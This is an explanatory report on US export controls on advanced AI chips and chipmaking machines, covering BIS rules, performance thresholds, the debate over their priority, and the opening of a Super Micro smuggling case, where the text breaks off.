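# The limits of US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment

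## How US export controls on chips and chipmaking tools work

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make those chips, chiefly to keep China from getting either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licences and pursues violators. The official reason for the controls is military. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022), the first rule in the series, links the chips to China's defence modernisation and to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of using civilian technology to support the armed forces. It also raises concerns about weapons design and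 mass surveillance, and later rules add cyberattacks.

Chips have continued to reach Chinese users despite the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes persistent attempts to get round them using shell companies, foreign subsidiaries, shipments via other countries, and data centres outside China. Each route depends on who holds a chip at a given moment and what the law requires of that holder.

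### From design to data centre

US companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but do not own factories to make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, this is usually TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry builds the circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. The foundry, or a company that specialises in assembly and testing, then packages the chip by joining one or more processor dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed beside the processor so that data reach it quickly. South Korean and American companies make almost all HBM. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, both American, put the finished chips in servers, which they sell to data-centre owners, often through resellers. The owners may rent the computing power to customers in other countries,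 who never take possession of the chips.

The AI policy think tank IAPS reports in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* that making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, and that those machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new factory. American, European and Japanese companies supply the most important machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and cost up to nearly $400 million each.

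CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, argues that controls on chipmaking machines are more likely to work than controls on chips, because the machines are built in small numbers and are heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain. Chips are made by the million and fit in a pocket, which explains why so much of the reported smuggling involves them. Smuggling enough for a serious AI data centre is harder than their size suggests, though, since it needs thousands of chips and these mostly travel inside bulky servers.

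### The statute and the regulations

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018. The act makes it US policy to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential in a way that would harm US security. It also allows controls for foreign policy reasons, including human rights. BIS implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that set out which goods need a licence for which destinations, users and uses.

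The regulations cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers, whose present definitions date from a rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2016). If a company ships a server from California to Singapore, that is an export. If the Singaporean buyer sends it on to Thailand, that is a reexport, and if the Thai buyer hands it to another company inside Thailand, that is an in-country transfer. Any of these steps may need a US licence, even when neither party is American. US jurisdiction therefore extends beyond the first sale, but BIS has to find out about later sales to enforce it.

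Most licence requirements depend on the item and its destination. Every entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a classification number, such as 3A090 for AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, and refers to groups of countries. China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. In October 2023, BIS extended the strict chip rules from China to Macau and the rest of Group D:5, which then had 22 countries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023). It also began to require licences for most countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because chips sold there might end up in China.

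Other requirements depend on the buyer. The Entity List names organisations, including Huawei, to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. A listed company can get around this by setting up or buying another company with a different name. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending listings to affiliates at least 50% owned by listed companies. It then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

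Since November 2023, a broader test of the buyer has applied to AI chips. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself operates. A German subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a licence for chips that a German-owned company can generally buy without one. To apply this headquarters test, a seller has to know who controls the buyer, which a shipping address does not show.

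The intended use can also trigger a licence requirement. A fairly ordinary chipmaking machine that would not otherwise need a licence may need one if the seller knows that the customer will use it to make advanced chips. A related rule restricts Americans from helping to develop or produce such chips in China, whatever equipment is used.

### Goods made outside the United States

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates them through its *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. Under these rules, an item made abroad is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major components are themselves such products. TSMC's factories use American machines and software, so the chips they make can fall under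 US law.

An item can be subject to US export law without needing a licence. The exporter has to work out whether it needs one from the item, the destination, the user and the use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that each foreign direct product rule covers only a particular combination of these. The October 2022 rule created one for advanced chips and another for supercomputers, and widened an older one for companies on the Entity List. In December 2024 BIS added rules for chipmaking machines, which can cover a foreign machine merely because it contains a chip whose production requires US technology. A Japanese toolmaker may therefore need a US licence to ship its own product to China.

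All this leverage exists because, in BIS's judgement, it is extremely hard to make chips above the control thresholds without American tools. If Chinese factories learn to make them without those tools, the foreign direct product rules will no longer apply to the chips those factories make.

### How BIS decides on a licence

A licence is an individual authorisation from BIS. A licence exception, set out in the regulations, lets an exporter that meets the stated conditions export without applying for a licence. When a company applies for a licence, BIS and other agencies review the application under a policy that largely determines the outcome in advance.

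Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it, and under a presumption of approval they grant it unless there is a strong reason to refuse. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption. The October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), set a presumption of denial for AI chips bound for arms-embargoed countries and Macau, or for companies with headquarters there, and a presumption of approval for the other countries it covered. If officials intend to refuse a license, they send the applicant a letter with their reasons, and the applicant has 45 days to change their minds.

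Licence review policies matter as much as the thresholds do, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change them without touching the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, subject to conditions. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so a Chinese company now has a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Johor, Malaysia.

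### What a seller has to know

Whether a company breaks the law when its chips end up in China often depends on what its staff knew. In criminal cases, the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls requires prosecutors to show that a person acted "willfully", which courts generally take to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

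Civil penalties are easier to impose because the clause on them has no requirement about the violator's state of mind. BIS can fine a company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence even if the company made an honest mistake, although it may consider the company's culpability when setting the amount. The fine can be $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke a violator's licences or bar it from exporting.

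Knowledge matters when it is part of the offence. For instance, it is unlawful to sell, transport, finance or service an item "with knowledge" that a violation has happened or is about to happen, and many controls on use apply only if the seller knows of the use. Chip designers and server makers are usually in this position when their goods pass through a reseller. The sale to the reseller may have needed no licence, and the maker's liability then tends to depend on what it knew about the reseller's next step.

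The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is so. Officials may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them. A commentary on the legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement calls this an equal alternative to actual knowledge and warns exporters to expect regulators to rely on it. A seller therefore gains no protection by avoiding questions, at least in a civil case. It is less clear how much a seller must ask when nothing looks wrong.

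BIS addresses this problem partly with "red flags", published warning signs that a seller must investigate before proceeding with a sale. In October 2023 it told foundries to treat as a red flag any order for a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds, that customers could misstate a chip's performance, and that contracts could forbid foundries from examining the design files. So in January 2025 it began requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless, broadly, an approved or authorised designer vouches for its performance or the transistor count is verifiably low.

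### Measuring a chip

The control on AI chips rests on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The full definition is in a February 2025 correction to the foundry rule, also titled the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add calculations, in trillions per second. These calculations make up most of the work in an AI model. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count one multiplication plus one addition as two operations, so the result is usually the advertised operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the size of the input numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and if it has several processing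 units, their results are added.

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 8, the bit length, gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. At 16 bits the chip performs about half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary dense rate.

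The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the processor dies that use modern, non-planar transistors. Without this measure, a buyer could assemble the same total computing power from smaller chips, each below the TPP limit. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table.

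| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. The density test matters for chips below that threshold. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, which puts it in the stricter class, 3A090.a. If the die is 400 square millimetres, the density is 5 and the chip falls in 3A090.b, where a notice to BIS can replace a licence for some sales. At 800 square millimetres, the density is 2.5 and the chip falls outside 3A090 altogether. A designer can therefore avoid the control by using more silicon for the same performance, which costs more. Chips for gaming and other consumer uses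 are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package.

TPP measures only arithmetic, not how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, though those speeds are what limit performance on many AI tasks. The October 2022 rule also tested the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links but about the same arithmetic performance. BIS dropped the link test a year later, after learning that uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. In January 2026 it added the first memory test to its chip licensing policy, limiting case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

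Researchers often add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. The simplest conversion divides a chip's TPP by 15,800, so a chip at the 4,800 threshold counts as 0.3 and one at the new limit of 21,000 counts as 1.3. The same conversion works for whole data centres. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power, for example, has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Like TPP, this conversion ignores differences such as memory speed. An H200 counts as one because it has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, even though its memory is much faster. Some researchers weigh chips differently, so totals from different studies may not match exactly.

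### The rules since 2022

The controls have changed almost every year, usually at short notice. The 2018 act frees BIS from the normal duty to publish a proposal and hear comments before issuing a rule. The bureau has mostly used "interim final rules", which take effect at once or within weeks, and has taken comments afterwards. Companies objected to this after the first rule. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rule was so complex but simplified the chip entry anyway. It told those who wanted more notice that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts.

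Writing the rules in haste has led to errors. The foundry rule of January 2025 needed a correction within a month because the licence table had omitted 3A090.a, the class of the most powerful chips, from a row that was supposed to cover it.

The AI Diffusion Rule caused longer confusion. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to every country, with exceptions for sales it considered low-risk. It also placed new controls on the unpublished model weights of certain advanced AI models, meaning the learned numbers that make a model work. Industry and several US partners protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the main requirements, the Trump administration's BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement,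 as an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.

BIS did not formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, however, and its text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The rule had absorbed the older headquarters test for the most powerful chips, and exporters asked whether that test had lapsed too. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it stated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test had applied since November 2023 and still did. Until further notice, though, it let bona fide data-centre operators keep using chips they already had. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model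 weights. It kept a few pieces, such as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

| Date | Step | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip and machine controls | Licences for AI chips, supercomputer parts and advanced chipmaking machines bound for China |
| October 2023 | Revised chip and machine controls | TPP and density thresholds, more countries, headquarters test |
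| December 2024 | Memory and machine controls | Licences for high-bandwidth memory and more machines, including some made abroad |
| January 2025 | Foundry rule | Foundries must presume that advanced chips are controlled unless shown otherwise |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, control on model weights |
| May 2025 | Non-enforcement decision | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule but leaves its text in place |
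| January 2026 | New licence policy | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips sold to China and Macau |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Licences for chips used to rent large-scale computing power to Chinese companies; most of the AI Diffusion Rule repealed |

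## Why some want export controls to be a government priority, and why others disagree

Many supporters of these rules want the government to put far more weight behind them. Chris McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines deserve "sustained, strategic focus at the highest levels of government". McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee for the Hudson Institute, another think tank. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

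1. The most capable AI models need very large amounts of computing power.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of the chips that provide it and of the machines that make those chips.
3. China cannot replace that supply soon.
4. Advanced AI has important military and intelligence uses.
5. Denying China chips and machines therefore buys the United States time that other policies cannot.

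The conclusion is that export controls belong near the top of the government's AI policies. Some people agree with only parts of this argument. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, have written about the military uses, and leaders of Chinese AI companies have said they badly need chips.

### Whether frontier AI depends on computing power

Feith says talent, capital, energy, data and computing power will settle the competition with China, and thinks "the decisive factor is likely to be compute". A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. China has plenty of engineers and energy, so he thinks chips are its greatest weakness.

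Some of the best evidence for this comes from China. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips is the main thing holding them back. Executives may have their own reasons for saying so, but DeepSeek's experience supports their claim. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

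A country may not need the most chips to build a model close to the best. China has a small fraction of America's computing power, but in July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Kimi K3 beat every US model except the two newest in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

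### The gap in computing power

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These estimates from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* rely on customs records and show where chips are located. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead, and estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, while Google alone had about 25%.

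The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. Rented chips would raise it further. The United States is far ahead on any of these counts. The gap between individual data centres is also wide, which matters because a large training run needs many chips working closely together. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

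Export controls do not fully explain why American companies own more advanced chips than Chinese companies. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* puts private AI investment in the United States at about twelve times China's, so American companies would probably own many more chips even without the controls.

The supply of chipmaking equipment is even more concentrated. McGuire reports that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies have 80–85% of the world market and all of the market for the most advanced lithography and inspection tools. Two of the five are outside the United States, so US control over this supply depends on cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments. McGuire complains that they still allow some sales and repairs that US rules forbid.

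### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of the estimates.

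Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. IFP expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, and the United States the equivalent of 6.89 million. By the TPP formula, one B300 is worth about 3.4 H100s. If IFP converts chips in the same way, its figures amount to about 210,000–550,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 24 million for the United States.

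Most of the disagreement between IFP and Epoch AI must be about Huawei's output, because their American totals are almost the same after conversion. This is so even though IFP compares Huawei with all US production, which should make its percentage lower, and Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia alone. Huawei's output in 2026 depends heavily on memory, and Chinese factories have only begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets around the shortage by putting slower memory in 750,000 chips and foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier, in another 430,000. Anyone who expects less from these sources will reach an estimate closer to IFP's.

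The same question of memory governs Epoch AI's projections:

| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese-made HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
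| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Huawei's share doubles between 2026 and 2028 if only Chinese-made HBM is counted, though it starts so low that it remains tiny. The fall from 4% to 1% that some people quote as proof that Huawei is slipping mixes two measures. Epoch AI calls the smuggling case in the table implausibly large, since the memory would cost over $40 billion.

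These figures do not cover all Chinese production, because Cambricon, Alibaba and others design AI chips too. They also measure only arithmetic. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory speed, with Epoch AI expecting it to reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, and it links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so users get less than the hardware's specified performance. None of this is nearly enough to close a 25-fold gap, so the claim that China cannot soon replace foreign chips looks sound until at least 2028. After that, it depends on chipmaking machines. McGuire quotes the head of ASML as saying that China is 10–15 years from making machines comparable to the company's most advanced ones.

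### Military and intelligence uses

McGuire says advanced chips help with weapons ranging from autonomous systems to nuclear and hypersonic ones, which engineers model on computers. Feith fears that governments will use AI to track and coerce individuals. He also points to Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the 2025 war, and to Ukraine's drone attack on bombers deep inside Russia. These attacks show that precise targeting matters in war, but not how much computing power the attackers used. A drone can carry only a small chip, and controls on data-centre chips will do little to stop a country from building drones.

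The link is closer for work that uses large general-purpose models. The CNAS report *Red Lines*, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), judges the leading Chinese models good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but adds that energy use and slow responses have so far prevented wide deployment. More and better chips would ease both problems, which supports the case for denying China those chips.

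Among military uses of AI, cyberattacks have the strongest test results. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, without human help. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended one. Intelligence agencies also have reason to care about AI's effect on encryption. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency joined technology companies in urging organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI (McGuire, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026).

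### How far behind Chinese models are

If denying China advanced chips delays its AI progress, Chinese models should trail American ones. The US government's latest overall estimate of the gap seems to be from May 2026, when the Commerce Department's CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, about eight months behind the frontier. A month later, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. That may be why there is no newer overall figure.

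The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, published in July and updated in August, is more recent, but it covers only cyber skills and does not estimate the lag in months. UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind the best US models. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, while the best US models reached step 28.5. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so about 20 times.

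Other estimates of the lag are mostly shorter than eight months, and some are shrinking:

- Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.
- For open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, Epoch AI has measured an average lag of four months since January 2026.
- On cyber skills alone, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a UK AISI estimate of four to seven months for leading open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
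- CNAS gives a range of three to twelve months.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues that Kimi K3 overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lags by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, which quotes from his report, *China has caught up in frontier AI*. The October rankings gave him some support. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report, puts Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index, three points behind the best US model.

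Part of the disagreement is about how to measure China's lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a Chinese model usually scores between two US models, and the analyst has to choose which one to count from. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, scored between GPT-5 of August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025 on the British cyber tests. The lag is about eight months counting from GPT-5 and about five counting from Opus. scaling01 prefers to draw smooth trend lines through each country's results and measure the distance between them, though this can hide a sudden jump, which K3 may have been.

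The measured gap also depends on the test. K3 was near the top of general rankings but far from the top at attacking networks, and Clark reports a somewhat longer lag on long cyber tasks than on short ones. The cyber results are probably more relevant to anyone worried mainly about military use. Most of these comparisons also exclude unreleased models.

A lag of four to eight months is hard to interpret as evidence about export controls. Critics can say that an enormous advantage in chips has produced only a small lead. Supporters can answer that Chinese companies narrowed the gap with smuggled and rented chips, and by distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Feith says Chinese labs do this to American models on a large scale. Both sides may be right. Chips may matter a great deal for leading but less for following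 closely, because a lab that learns from a finished model needs less computing power than the one that built it.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

The oldest objection is that a country cut off from foreign chips will learn to make its own. Huawei's sales fit this account. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China after the United States tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

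The controls may help Huawei's software even more than its sales. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is good partly because leading AI companies push it to its limits and Nvidia fixes the problems they find. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips are now testing Huawei's equivalent, CANN, in the same way. Epoch AI thinks that this could make Huawei's chips improve faster than their specifications suggest, but that the process has barely begun and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

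Feith replies that the Chinese government wanted self-reliance long before the chip controls. China built strong industries in solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and electric cars, none of which faced comparable US controls. King's College London traces China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 back to 2017, five years before the first chip rule. Feith argues that selling more to China would "subsidize" its drive for self-reliance rather than prevent it.

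This reply shows that Beijing would have backed Huawei anyway, but not that Alibaba or DeepSeek would have bought Huawei's chips if they had been free to buy Nvidia's. But Beijing may not give them that choice. The United States agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, yet by April 2026 no H200s had reached China, and Feith suspects that some Chinese officials want to force the country's labs to use Huawei's chips. If he is right, loosening the controls would do less to keep China dependent on American chips than supporters of loosening hope.

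The objection is much weaker against controls on chipmaking machines. A ban on chips gives Huawei more customers, but the machine controls limit how many chips its factories can make for them. Banning the chips while selling the machines would give Huawei both the customers and the means to supply them. McGuire treats the machine controls as the foundation of the whole policy because the United States can withhold AI chips only as long as China cannot make them.

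### Lost revenue

Nvidia and the American toolmakers pay for research out of sales, so losing China could slow that research. For Nvidia, the loss looks modest at present. Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, which would bring in roughly $240 billion at about $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for a B300. Huawei expects $12 billion from its own AI chips, which is 5% of that. Nvidia would also struggle to make many more chips, because memory is so scarce that, according to Epoch AI, the company is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip. A chip sold in China may therefore be one that an American customer does not get. The loss will grow if supply catches up with demand, since Tom's Hardware cites a projection of $67 billion for the Chinese market by 2030.

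Toolmakers have a better complaint, which is that when US rules stop an American company from selling to a Chinese factory, a Japanese or Dutch company can often take the order. McGuire agrees that this has happened at several advanced factories, and that American companies have lost market share while China still got the equipment. He concludes that allies should adopt the US rules in full, but the toolmakers' complaint still holds if they refuse.

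Feith also rejects sales in China as a measure of success. American companies sell cloud services, models and applications as well as chips, and Chinese companies with better chips would compete with them for customers in other countries. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but a company that sells only chips would still lose sales in China.

### Efficient training and open models

Chinese engineers have found ways to get more out of limited hardware. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two. Companies handle users' requests together in large batches, and they split the work of answering each request so that one group of chips processes the question and another generates the reply. Huawei designed the 950PR, a version of its newest chip, for the first stage, which can run on slower memory.

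Supporters answer that more efficient methods help everyone. A method that halves the cost of training lets a Chinese lab match last year's American model, but it also lets an American lab with 20 times the chips build a better one. Epoch AI similarly argues that methods that need less memory would ease the memory shortage for Nvidia as well as Huawei.

This answer is good enough if the danger is that China will overtake the United States, since a constant lead protects against that. But if the danger is that China, or anyone else, will have a model able to attack power grids or help with biological weapons, greater efficiency makes that possible sooner, whatever lead the United States keeps. Open-weight models add to this second danger because export controls can't take back a model once a company has published it, and someone in a third country can run it without access to the chips that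 trained it. The CNAS researchers report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%. They also found that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, so the Chinese models are spreading quickly.

### Retaliation and bargaining

China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. It dominates their supply and has cut off exports of both the metals and the magnets to the United States. SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get them back. According to Feith, the administration also shelved the rule on affiliates of listed companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

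China also has a lot to lose from such a contest. McGuire notes that China imported $385 billion worth of semiconductors in 2024, more than it spent on oil or any other good, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. But even a government that is more exposed overall can win a concession by threatening the supply of something the other side cannot do without for the next few months, and China has done that successfully.

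These concessions raise another objection, which some of the controls' strongest supporters share. If officials trade controls away in negotiations, China has a reason to retaliate against each new rule, and companies have a reason to wait for the next deal. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and by December had approved the far more powerful H200. Feith, who wants tighter controls, told senators that chip policy had become "less clear". Congress could put the limits into law so that an administration cannot bargain with them. The AI Overwatch Act would do this for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, for at least 18 months, but it would also rule out a concession that might one day be worth making. McGuire expects Congress to pass the act by the end of 2026.

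### Working and deserving priority

The evidence that the controls hold back Chinese chip production is strong: Huawei is short of memory, its factories cannot buy the best machines, and its customers would rather have Nvidia chips. It is much harder to show that the controls deserve priority, because that means showing that more money, staff and diplomatic effort would achieve more here than in other parts of AI policy.

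The best reason to make export controls a priority is that delays have lasting effects. Before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of it. Epoch AI calculates that this was enough for 1–2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips and expects it to last into 2026, more than a year after the restriction. Delays in restricting chipmaking machines can matter for longer still, because the machines last far longer than a stockpile of memory. Only a few companies make the most important machines, so a small number of decisions can also have a large effect.

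Other policies address dangers that chip controls cannot, including those from models that already exist. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release, and that the government share warnings about threats with companies and allies. The reported order to CAISI to stop publishing would, if the report is accurate, run counter to that recommendation. Protecting American models from distillation might also preserve more of the lead for less money. Feith wants Congress to act on that too and calls the various bills "complementary". They may well be, but they compete for the attention of the same few officials and committees.

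To rank these policies, one would want to know how many months of the Chinese lag come from export controls, but no published estimate isolates that figure. The coming year may not settle the question either. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under pressure from both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens while both are in force, supporters of either policy will be able to attribute the change to it.

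## Super Micro servers diverted through a Thai company

Export controls can hold China back only if they keep most of the chips out. US prosecutors have described in unusual detail how one very large smuggling scheme allegedly worked. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed an indictment charging three men connected with Super Micro, the California server maker, with conspiring to send servers full of Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The sums involved are many times those in the other main chip-smuggling prosecutions of 2025 and 2026. One of the three men has since pleaded guilty.

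### The alleged scheme

The best-known defendant is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was a senior vice president and board member. Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer".

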